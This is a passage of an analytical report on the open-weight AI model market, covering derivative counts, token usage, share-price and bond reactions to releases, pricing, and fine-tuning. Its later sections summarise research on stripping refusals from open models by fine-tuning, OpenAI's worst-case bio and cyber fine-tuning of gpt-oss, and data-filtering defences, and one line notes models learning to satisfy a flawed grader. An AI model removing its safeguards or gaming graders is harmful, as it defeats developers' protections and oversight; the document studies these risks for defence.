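Making a derivative takes more effort than downloading a model, so derivative counts are better evidence of what developers depend on. Constellation Research quotes the August report's counts of 151,448 derivatives for Qwen, 2.6 times Meta's total, and 82,506 for Google. People published between 180 and 210 new Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026, including weeks without a major release. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, and here too the difference may lie in what it counts. Hugging Face's March report counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 including every model with Qwen in its tags.

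Qwen took this position from Meta in about two years. According to Lambert and Brand, Qwen's share of new fine-tuned models and adapters rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44 percent in August 2024, then fell to 11 percent. Europe's share fell further, from 58 percent in January 2024, when Mistral's early models were the usual choice, to 4 percent.

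These figures show that developers change base models. Such a lead has twice collapsed within two years, which counts against the fear that whoever publishes the most popular base model locks everyone in. Qwen's lead may last longer. theCUBE Research argues that a family covering many sizes is more likely to become a standard than a single frontier model, because developers can move from a laptop to a large server without switching families. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption helps Chinese developers improve their models, and better models bring further adoption. Jamison and Yu's estimate of how much adoption improves an owner's next model weakly supports this.

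Many derivatives are format conversions that add no new ability. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses on personal computers. Qwen published only 54 of them. These conversions widen access by letting models run on cheaper hardware, but making one may take only a free program and a few hours. Lambert and Brand exclude them when calculating shares of new derivatives, so their figures are a better guide to adaptation.

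Most American open models released in 2026 with more than 100 billion weights build on Chinese models. An American company that does this depends on a Chinese developer for its next base model. Open weights have therefore expanded the group of organisations able to offer a large model much more than the group able to train one from scratch.

### Tokens and revenue

Token counts reflect actual use more closely than downloads do, and the best public source for them is OpenRouter. Its figures for the ten most used open models each month, analysed by Lambert and Brand, show that its customers switch models quickly. Meta's share of the tokens processed by these top ten models fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to none by August. DeepSeek's share reached 75.6 percent in June 2025 but was 31.1 percent the following January, when a model that Xiaomi had released only in December already had 27.2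 percent.

Meta's zero means only that none of its models made the top ten, so some customers may still have used them. But the pattern supports the argument that open weights make it easy to leave a supplier. Downloads can also be a very misleading measure of use. DeepSeek led open-model use on OpenRouter in a period when its V3.2 had relatively few downloads.

Mozilla reports that by August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter had published weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. DeepSeek took first place for weekly requests on 3 August, after Google had held it for 51 weeks.

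OpenRouter's customers are not typical of the market. They have chosen a service that makes it easy to compare and change models, and many are probably more sensitive to price than the average company. Its data excludes people who use ChatGPT or Claude through the developers' own apps, and companies, such as banks, that buy directly from OpenAI. *Economies of Open Intelligence* rejected OpenRouter as a measure of open-model use partly because its traffic leans towards models that customers can't get through an API elsewhere. The data also excludes private deployments of open models, which biases the figures against open models.

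A wider comparison is less favourable to open models. The Open Source Initiative, citing an earlier edition of Mozilla's report, puts them at 20 percent of tokens and 4 percent of revenue. *Economies of Open Intelligence* cites research that gives closed models 80 percent of usage and 95 percent of revenue, figures so similar that both may rest on the same data. With 20 percent of tokens and 4 percent of revenue, open models earn a sixth as much per token as closed ones:

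$$\frac{4/20}{96/80} = \frac{0.2}{1.2} = \frac{1}{6}$$

The relevant share depends on the kind of concentration. Revenue pays for the next training run, so open models, with a 4 percent share, provide very little of the money for future development, and their developers need other income. The share of usage is more relevant to control over access, since it indicates how much work already runs on models that no single company can withdraw. Neither share measures the discount that a closed developer gives a customer who threatens to switch.

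### Why fewer open models reach production

A 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData suggests that open models are popular with developers but harder to deploy. Of the developers surveyed, 79 percent used open models and 71 percent used closed ones. Half used both, so open models often supplement closed ones instead of replacing them. These percentages leave no room for developers who used neither, so they describe only people who had already adopted some kind of model.

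Open models reach production, meaning real use by customers or staff, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributes this to tooling, the software and services that surround a model. Its best evidence is a comparison between teams that still used open models and teams that had given them up. The two groups were about equally likely to name cost and compliance, but teams that had given up open models were more likely to name operational problems. Larger companies were also better than smaller ones at getting closed models into production, but no better with open ones, which suggests that money isn't the main obstacle.

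Developers' complaints are more mixed. Of 1,411 developers sampled, 27 percent named high infrastructure or computing costs, the most common complaint. Others named security, privacy or compliance (26 percent), maintenance (24 percent), the complexity of deployment (23 percent) and a lack of specialised support (22 percent). Only 17 percent said that the models didn't perform well enough. That supports Mozilla's view that capability is not the main problem, but teams that ruled out open models as too weak before trying one would have had little reason to complain about deployment.

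Closed developers sell much of what these teams lack. Their services come with security audits and compliance with health-privacy rules, which a team running its own model has to arrange itself. A team that rents an open model from a host has less to arrange, because the host maintains the machines and may supply the audit and compliance documents.

The survey counts developers, so someone who tried an open model once is given the same weight as a company that processes a billion tokens a day. This helps explain how open models can have more users than closed ones in the survey but only a fifth of the tokens in other data. Mozilla also promotes open-source AI. Its finding that open models trail in production runs against that interest, so it is more credible than its headline about their popularity.

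### Who will own the channels

Most people find open models through a few intermediaries, and two of the most important have agreed to be acquired. In early September 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face* reports that roughly $11.9 billion would go to investors and up to about $1 billion in shares would be used to retain employees. UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia's $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face* cites Nvidia's figures that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the platform.

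As a seller of chips, Nvidia has little reason to make models scarce. The more plausible danger is that it would favour its own chips, for example by making versions optimised for its hardware the default download or by giving rival chip makers such as AMD slower support. It could also learn before its competitors which models and chips are gaining users. None of this would stop anyone from downloading a model, but it could reduce competition in hardware.

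Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the platform would stay open to models, software frameworks, clouds and computing platforms from across the industry, and that users wouldn't need Nvidia's chips. The promise covers access more clearly than equal treatment, because a platform can accept every model and chip and still rank some of them first.

US antitrust officials are looking at the same issue. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters story from October, reports that the Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia gain control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. The questions add to a broader investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. That investigation has also covered Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers.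 Nvidia promised continued open access in that deal too. The department routinely questions companies about proposed mergers, and the inquiry may lead to no action. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027.

In November, Huang's resignation raised doubts about whether Nvidia would keep supporting open models. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, pledged to continue the work regardless of who led Nvidia. The episode shows why a binding commitment to the Justice Department, which would survive a change of management, is stronger than a neutrality promise that depends on one executive's enthusiasm.

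If Nvidia abused its position, individual users could move to ModelScope or another host. Moving the whole community would be harder, because the Hub holds at least 3 million models, along with their documentation and the links between base models and derivatives, and many programs download from it automatically.

The payments company Stripe agreed on 19 August 2026 to buy OpenRouter. Stripe doesn't mainly sell models or chips, so it has a less obvious motive than Nvidia to favour particular suppliers. But OpenRouter routes customers' requests, so it can influence which model or host they try, and a small change in its default settings could move a lot of traffic. To be usefully neutral, it would need to publish how it ranks hosts and whether any of them pay for a better position.

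Both purchases could also affect what outsiders know about this market. Lambert and Brand relied on private data from Hugging Face and OpenRouter, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* used Hugging Face's internal logs. If the new owners stopped sharing such data, researchers could still collect public download counts but could no longer remove repeated downloads by the same user.

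## What open releases did to prices and share prices

If open models weaken closed developers, those developers should have to charge less, and investors should value them less. Model prices and share prices are public, so they are easier to study than the private use of downloaded models. After two prominent Chinese releases, share prices fell most for a chip maker and other Chinese AI developers, not for the American companies that sell closed models. Everyday models now cost customers less, but some of the most capable closed models cost more per token than their predecessors.

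### How an event study works

An event study compares the change in a price around an event with the change economists would have expected without it. For a company's shares, they usually base the expectation on the wider market:

$$\text{abnormal return} = R - (\alpha + \beta R_m)$$

$R$ is the share's return over the chosen days and $R_m$ is the market's. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are estimated from how the share moved with the market in earlier months. Suppose a share has an $\alpha$ of zero and usually moves 1.5 percent when the market moves 1 percent. If the market falls 2 percent around a release and the share falls 8 percent, the expected fall is 3 percent and the abnormal return is −5 percent.

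That 5 percent also includes the effect of any other news about the company on those days. A shorter window includes less of this news, but it can miss trades by investors who heard early or reacted late. If the release pushed down the whole market, subtracting the market's fall also removes part of the release's effect.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares that release with Kimi K3's. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, reports returns without subtracting an expected return, so his comparison is simpler than a full event study.

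| Share, index or future | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| OpenAI (futures on its expected shares) | No figure | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures on its expected shares) | No figure | −1.8% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
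| MiniMax | No figure | −17.1% |
| Z.ai (listed as Zhipu AI) | No figure | −35.1% |

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January, but share prices moved mainly a week later, after outside analyses had circulated. Investors were reacting to R1's low cost. DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on computing for the base model and $0.3 million on a later stage of training, compared with outside estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B. It charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. The training figures left out earlier research, and analysts later questioned them. But if frontier models could be nearly that cheap, developers would need fewer chips than investors had assumed, which explains why Nvidia's shares fell so far.

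Kimi K3 brought no such news about costs. Moonshot charged half as much per output token as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model on the Artificial Analysis tests. Running all the tests cost $2,437 with K3, 29 percent less than with Sol but 3.4 times as much as with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Taboga concludes that investors learned of another credible supplier, not of a cheaper way to make models. Z.ai had the most to lose, because GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 came out.

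Nvidia fell 14 percentage points more than the Nasdaq 100 after R1, but only 1.5 points more after K3. This comparison is a crude way to adjust for the market, and the two figures aren't quite comparable because the first covers one day of trading and the second covers two. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July chip shares were already falling and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Taboga therefore makes no causal claim. He notes that the falls aren't even upper limits on the effects of the releases, because other news may have held prices up.

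He suggests that Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi held steady in July because they have cloud services, devices and customer relationships that a rival model doesn't replace. A simpler explanation is that models are too small a part of these conglomerates to move their share prices much. If models make up 5 percent of a conglomerate's value and lose 35 percent of their worth, its shares fall by less than 2 percent. Alibaba's model business could have lost as large a share of its value as Z.ai's with no noticeable effect on Alibaba's share price.

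Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights when these shares fell. Investors knew the weights were coming, but a closed model with the same scores might have hurt Z.ai's shares just as much. The July episode is therefore better evidence that share prices respond to a new competitor than that they respond to openness.

### Whether investors misjudged R1

The fall in chip demand that investors feared in January 2025 did not happen. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. On OpenRouter, weekly use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI grew almost fortyfold between R1's release and July 2026, although their share of traffic fell.

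Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource more efficient to use increases the total amount people use. Whether it applies depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which usage rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is $\varepsilon$ and the price falls to a fraction $p$ of its old level, spending changes by a factor of

$$p \times p^{-\varepsilon} = p^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

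Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate a price elasticity of demand just above one. With an elasticity of 1.1, halving the price would raise usage by 114 percent but spending by only 7 percent. If chip use per token falls in line with the price, demand for chips also rises by only 7 percent, which is far too little to explain Nvidia's growth.

Their estimate comes from day-to-day price differences between companies hosting the same model, so it may miss products that businesses build over the following year because tokens are cheap. Still, most of the growth probably had other causes, such as better models and the spread of agents, which use many more tokens per task. Nvidia might have sold more without R1. Investors seem to have been wrong about the direction of demand, but nobody can tell from Nvidia's later revenue how much of the 17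 percent fall in its share price was a mistake.

### Bond yields around 47 releases

R1 and K3 are famous partly because share prices fell, so they make a poor sample. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, by the economist Daniel Björkegren, covers 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. It looks mainly at US government bond yields. In theory, long-term interest rates rise if people come to expect either great abundance or human extinction, because both make saving less worthwhile.

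Björkegren follows yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. The windows often overlap, so he estimates the effects of open and closed releases together:

$$\Delta y_t = \mu + \sum_{s=-15}^{15}\left(\alpha_s N^{\text{open}}_{t,s} + \beta_s N^{\text{closed}}_{t,s}\right) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\Delta y_t$ is the change in the yield on day $t$, $\mu$ is the usual daily trend, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the part that the equation doesn't explain. $N^{\text{open}}_{t,s}$ counts the open releases $s$ trading days before day $t$, and a negative $s$ means the release comes after day $t$. The sum of the $\alpha_s$ is the total change in the yield around a typical open release, and the sum of the $\beta_s$ is the total change around a typical closed one.

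The yield on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. The difference of 27 to 30 basis points is unlikely to be due to chance. When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the effect was close to zero.

He checked whether some other difference between open and closed models explained the pattern. The model's score, its distance from the frontier, the change in forecasts of general AI and the nationality of an open model's developer all failed to explain it consistently. The pattern also held when he dropped individual releases. The evidence for a rise around open releases is weaker, because in several of his tests it wasn't clearly distinguishable from the ordinary trend.

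Attributing these movements to the releases assumes that developers choose dates unrelated to other news that moves bonds. Some of the movement started about seven trading days before a release, so information may have leaked or something else may have been driving yields. The 47 windows also add up to 1,457 trading days, roughly twice as many as the period contained, which left few days outside the windows for comparison.

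Even if the effect is real, it has several possible explanations. Open models might lead more companies to borrow for their own AI projects, or investors might expect open models to spread the gains differently. Björkegren doesn't claim to know which is right. His share-price results are more relevant to competition but inconclusive. Shares of large American technology companies did worse around open releases than closed ones in 2023 and 2024, but the difference was often statistically insignificant and didn't hold consistently once he added the 2025 releases.

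### Why customers pay more for closed models

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied prices and usage on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23, yet closed models processed about 80 percent of the tokens. On the GPQA science questions, open models scored about 90 percent as high as closed ones.

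Competition between hosts accounts for much of the price difference. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but they all charged the same price.

Many customers seemed to choose the worse deal. One of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 75 percent on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million tokens. GPT-4.1 scored 67 percent and cost $2.00, but customers used it far more. After adjusting for price and test scores, Nagle and Yue found that open models were used 63 to 88 percent less than comparable closed ones.

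They then calculated that spending on OpenRouter would fall by about 71 percent if every customer with a better and cheaper open alternative switched to it. The same percentage reduction across an estimated market of $35.1 billion in 2025 would save customers $24.8 billion a year.

The $24.8 billion is better understood as what customers pay for everything the benchmarks don't measure than as waste. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, so some of the alternatives that looked better were probably worse at the customers' actual work. OpenRouter handled only around 1 percent of the market. Nagle, who also works for the Linux Foundation, has some interest in a large figure, although he and Yue acknowledge most of these limits.

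The paper lists possible reasons for paying more, but its data can't separate them. Customers may have tuned their prompts to one model, may want a supplier they can sue, or may not know that a better model has come out. Some confuse a Chinese model with a Chinese host, and believe that questions they send to a DeepSeek model on an American server will reach China.

Demirer and colleagues found that OpenRouter's customers change models often, but that each new version of Anthropic's Sonnet drew customers mainly from older versions. This looks more like a preference for a particular supplier's models than an inability to switch.

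Customers' loyalty to closed models may also have been temporary. Taboga estimates that closed models from the four leading American developers had only 23 percent of OpenRouter's traffic by July 2026. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

Nagle and Yue also asked what would happen if open models disappeared and their users moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Total spending would rise by only 1 to 3.5 percent, or $350 million to $1.23 billion a year, because cheap closed models were available too. But this calculation assumes that closed developers wouldn't raise prices after losing open rivals. If they raised prices by 10 percent and kept their customers, the additional cost would be about $3.4 billion. Most of the benefit of open models could therefore go to people who use only closed ones.

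### What happened to prices in 2026

American businesses paid 41 percent less per token in September 2026 than at the peak in March, according to data from the spending platform Ramp. The average price its customers paid fell from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*).

The average price can fall without any seller cutting prices. Suppose frontier models cost $1.50 and all others cost $0.30. If the frontier models' share of usage drops from 53 to 45 percent, as it did on Ramp in about a month, the average price falls from 94 to 84 cents. YipitData, which sells market data, also cites greater use of caching as a cause, since customers pay less for text the model has already processed.

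In late July, OpenAI also cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model of that generation, by 80 percent and that of the mid-range Terra by 20 percent. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily usage rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra during the discounts, and that most of the share they gained came from other developers. OpenRouter's customers respond to the price of a single model far more strongly than an elasticity near one would suggest, because they can switch to that model from others.

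Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) attributes the price cuts to customers leaving for cheaper Chinese models. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI instead credited its own GPT-5.6 Sol with finding ways to run its models more efficiently. Ramp's chief economist emphasised the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 3.6 percent of businesses on Ramp used open or Chinese models. That figure probably excludes companies that buy software built on an open model, but it makes a mass departure to open models an unlikely cause of the cuts.

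The most capable models, by contrast, became more expensive. Tunguz, a technology investor, points out in *There's not enough AI* that Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, twice the price of Opus 5, and that the price of Google's flagship rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. Open models near the frontier were also no longer especially cheap. In July 2026, Tunguz found that the median one cost about 15 percent less than GPT-5.2, though the cheapest cost about 90 percent less.

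### How much of the fall is due to open models

Competition can remove a seller's profit margin, but it can't keep prices below cost for long, which limits how much of the fall in prices it can explain. Demirer and colleagues find that the price of 2023's state-of-the-art capability has fallen about a thousandfold. Even if 90 percent of the original price had been profit, removing it would have cut the price only tenfold. The remaining hundredfold fall would have to come from lower running costs, through better chips, more efficient software and smaller models that do the same work. Open developers contributed to some of these improvements by publishing their methods, but that is a different effect from price competition.

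Competition matters more for how much of a cost saving reaches customers. In the simplest textbook case, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a monopolist whose costs drop by 40 cents cuts its price by 20 cents, while competing hosts of an open model with the same saving cut theirs by the full 40. OpenAI's and Ars Technica's explanations for the Luna price cut can both be true, since efficiency made the cut affordable and rivals gave OpenAI a reason to make it. OpenAI's finance chief noted that Luna had become cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models, so the company evidently watches their prices.

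The difference in how prices changed for cheap and expensive models also suggests competition. Better chips and software should reduce costs for both, but the sharpest price cut came on a model with many open substitutes, while prices rose at the frontier, where there are few. However, frontier models may be larger and cost more to run, and OpenAI and Anthropic would compete for everyday work even if nobody published weights.

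Open models therefore probably limit what closed developers can charge for work that open models do well, but have little effect on the price of the newest capabilities. The size of that effect is unknown. Researchers could estimate it by using the price of a widely hosted open model to measure running costs, then checking whether the prices of closed models of similar size fell by more than those costs did. Closed developers don't publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders can't yet make this comparison reliably.

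The low use of open models on Ramp doesn't rule out such an effect, since the threat of switching may be enough. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, expects that if the closed developers raised prices fivefold overnight, huge numbers of customers would move to open models, especially for less demanding work, though he offers no data. If he is right, the licences of open models also affect customers of closed ones, because a hosting fee like Moonshot's for K3 raises the price a closed developer can charge before its customers leave.

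## What fine-tuning adds and what it removes

Open models hold down the price of work they already do well, and a company can extend that work to its own task by fine-tuning one. Anyone with a copy can also train away the refusals the developer put in. Both kinds of change usually cost far less than building a model, although the best-known commercial example may have been an exception.

### How fine-tuning works

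In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects requests together with the answers the model should give. The model assigns a probability to each token of the right answer, and training adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y_t$ is the $t$-th of the $T$ tokens in the answer. If the model gives every correct token a 20 percent chance, the loss is 1.61, and at 60 percent it falls to 0.51. Researchers also use the loss on ordinary text in a field, such as medical articles, as a rough measure of a model's knowledge of that field.

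Reinforcement fine-tuning needs only a way to score answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning needs someone to supply good ones. The model attempts a task several times, a program or another model grades each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Programming suits this method because a computer can run the code and check that it works. But generating every attempt takes a lot of computing power, and the model may learn to satisfy a badly designed grader without doing the task.

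Either method can change all of a model's weights or train only an adapter. The most common kind is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables called matrices. One with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 numbers, or about 16.8 million. The adapter leaves this matrix, $W$, as it is and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

$$W' = W + BA$$

With a rank of 16, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 65,536 numbers, so the adapter has 131,072, or 0.78 percent as many as $W$. The adapter compresses the 4,096 numbers that enter the layer into 16, then expands them back to 4,096, which limits how much it can change what the layer does. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) cautions that adapters may lack the capacity for everything a model could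 learn in pretraining, its initial training on general text.

Adapters mainly save memory. Standard training methods store about three extra numbers for each weight they change. At 32 bits each, these take up 84 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights, but only about 0.7 gigabytes for an adapter with 0.78 percent as many. The machine still has to hold the base model. After training, a host can keep one copy of the base model in memory and apply a different adapter for each customer.

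### Cursor's coding model

Cursor built Composer 2, the coding model it launched on 19 March 2026, by training the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further with reinforcement learning on coding. It called the result "coding intelligence at frontier level". *The Base Layer Will Be Open*, an essay from the investment firm Heavybit, recounts that within a day of the launch a developer inspecting the product's network traffic found an identifier that named the base model, which Cursor's vice-president of developer education later confirmed.

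Cursor had good reasons to do this. Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents, so relying on their models would make Cursor dependent on its competitors. Its product requires little knowledge of physics or biology, and its users' work provides training data. Heavybit argues that training a model from scratch would have meant paying again to teach it basic reasoning and tool use.

According to the vice-president, roughly a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations. If both figures are right, Cursor used about $17 \times 10^{24}$ operations, three times as many as Moonshot, and the combined total slightly exceeds the estimate for GPT-4. The vice-president was speaking informally and may have counted computing power differently from Epoch AI. But if the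 one-quarter figure is even roughly right, Composer 2 was much more than a minor adaptation of Kimi K2.5.

Since Cursor could pay for this much computing, it could probably have paid for the base model's final training run as well. Using Moonshot's weights also saved it the staff, failed experiments and months of work that come before such a run. Heavybit puts Cursor's value at about $50 billion and its 2026 revenue target at about $6 billion. Few start-ups could afford training on that scale, though many could train an adapter.

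The claim of frontier performance comes from Cursor itself, and Heavybit gives no test results to support it. The case is therefore better evidence that open weights help a large customer become a competitor than that fine-tuning makes an open model as good as the best closed ones.

### What the base model's developer still controls

Fine-tuning leaves the base model's architecture and most of its knowledge in place. An adapter fits only the matrices it was trained with, so a company that moves to a newer base model has to train a new one. It can reuse its data, test tasks and graders, which are probably more valuable to most companies than the adapter and make them less dependent on any one base developer. In Xu and colleagues' model, this sort of portable experience makes the openness trap disappear.

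Companies that build on open models still depend on others to publish the next base model, and they have no say in whether those developers keep their staff. Heavybit reports that Alibaba's Qwen team lost three senior members in ten weeks in early 2026, and that three leaders of Ai2, an American non-profit that publishes open models, left for Microsoft. Heavybit also expected most Chinese developers to close their best models eventually. Moonshot's tighter licence for K3 fits that forecast, but Alibaba's decision to release the weights of its largest Qwen model in August does not.

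Fine-tuned models also inherit the faults of their base models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that when many applications share a few base models, a bias or security weakness in one can make them all fail in related ways. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes open weights and so has no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem. The base developer can publish a corrected version, but companies that fine-tuned the old one may have to repeat the fine-tuning to benefit from it.

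A company that fine-tunes a model through a closed developer's service still depends on that developer, which decides what models and training methods to offer. In return, the company may get a stronger base model, and it doesn't need its own hardware.

Running the fine-tuning service gives the developer more ways to prevent misuse. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) divides defences into those that a developer applies before it offers a model, during fine-tuning and afterwards. Only a developer that runs the service can use all three kinds. It can screen the uploaded data, mix in examples of safe behaviour, or repair the model after training. Screening is fallible, since researchers have designed harmful training data that gets past it, but the developer can still close an abuser's account, although it could close a competitor's just as easily.

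### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They wanted to know how capable a skilled attacker could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and whether the result would exceed what existing models offered (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker who had millions of dollars to spend on computing but could not train a model of this quality from scratch. They produced a version that no longer refused requests, trained versions of the larger gpt-oss model for biology and for cybersecurity, and kept all of them private.

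They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged it to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. They also tested the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In biology, the extra training and a web browser raised the model's scores substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the most capable open model, though on most tests at least one other open model scored at or near the ordinary gpt-oss without a browser. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned model roughly matched o3 on average and scored three to five points above DeepSeek's model with a browser.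 It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had made training data for that skill.

In cybersecurity, the training achieved very little. The model trained on 264 hacking challenges, but its gain on a harder, held-out set was within the margin of error. It stayed below o3 on every test. In simulated networks, all the models scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches, which more hacking practice did not fix.

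This difference also matters to companies with ordinary purposes. Fine-tuning helped when the model had been refusing requests or could look up the information it lacked. It helped little with sustained work that the base model couldn't manage. The team had OpenAI's own training software and plenty of computing power, so a typical company probably wouldn't have done better with the same base model.

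OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to publish the weights. They thought the release might slightly increase what people could do in biology without significantly advancing the frontier.

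The comparison with other open models is flawed because the researchers fine-tuned only their own. The other models would presumably have scored higher with the same fine-tuning, so the study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the existing risk. It may also understate what an attacker could achieve, because the training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and the researchers did not try training the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original data.

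A conclusion from August 2025 also doesn't cover later models. By July 2026, Kimi K3 could sometimes complete a simulated 32-step network attack, even without malicious fine-tuning. Its developer would need to run new tests on it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release. Other developers may have run such tests privately, but outsiders can't take unreported results into account.

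### Safeguards on downloaded models

Fine-tuning can remove the safeguards from a downloadable model. Hossain and colleagues tested how widely this applies by altering 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had specially hardened. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful answers, and counted only alterations that lowered a general knowledge score by 10 percent or less. Every model scored above 0.74 after the alteration that raised its score the most.

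The researchers also built seven published defences into three models, and none reliably withstood the attacks while keeping the model useful. Among the five hardened models, the most resistant had a worst-case harm score 0.12 lower than the ordinary version, but it got about 18 percent on the general knowledge test, compared with 45 percent for the ordinary version. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to alter. The harm score measures how fully and convincingly a model answers, so a high score doesn't show that the model's instructions would work.

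Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests, and Tse and colleagues give the same warning. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its notes should repeat the safety tests afterwards, because the base developer's results no longer apply to the modified model.

Developers of new defences have often overestimated how much fine-tuning their methods can withstand. They report thousands or tens of thousands of steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, the best methods lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. Most of these methods start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material and are meant to stop it from using that material.

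### Keeping knowledge out of the model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning about biological threats by filtering their training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on a full set of documents and others on a filtered one. A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. In one version, a small language model then checked some of the flagged documents and returned harmless ones to the training data. The strictest version removed everything flagged, about 8 to 9 percent of documents. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

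O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with public questions that serve as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous biology. Many of the questions were easy to guess, and always choosing the longest of four answers gave a score of 46 percent. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that hid the list of options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. The filtered models showed no visible loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

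The filtered models also resisted later fine-tuning. The team trained them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subjects, for up to 10,000 steps. They resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best existing defences. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid a defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal response to a harmful subject.

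Filtering failed when the model received the missing information along with the question. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the relevant summary. Someone who connects such a model to a search engine could therefore supply much of what the filter removed. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it documents.

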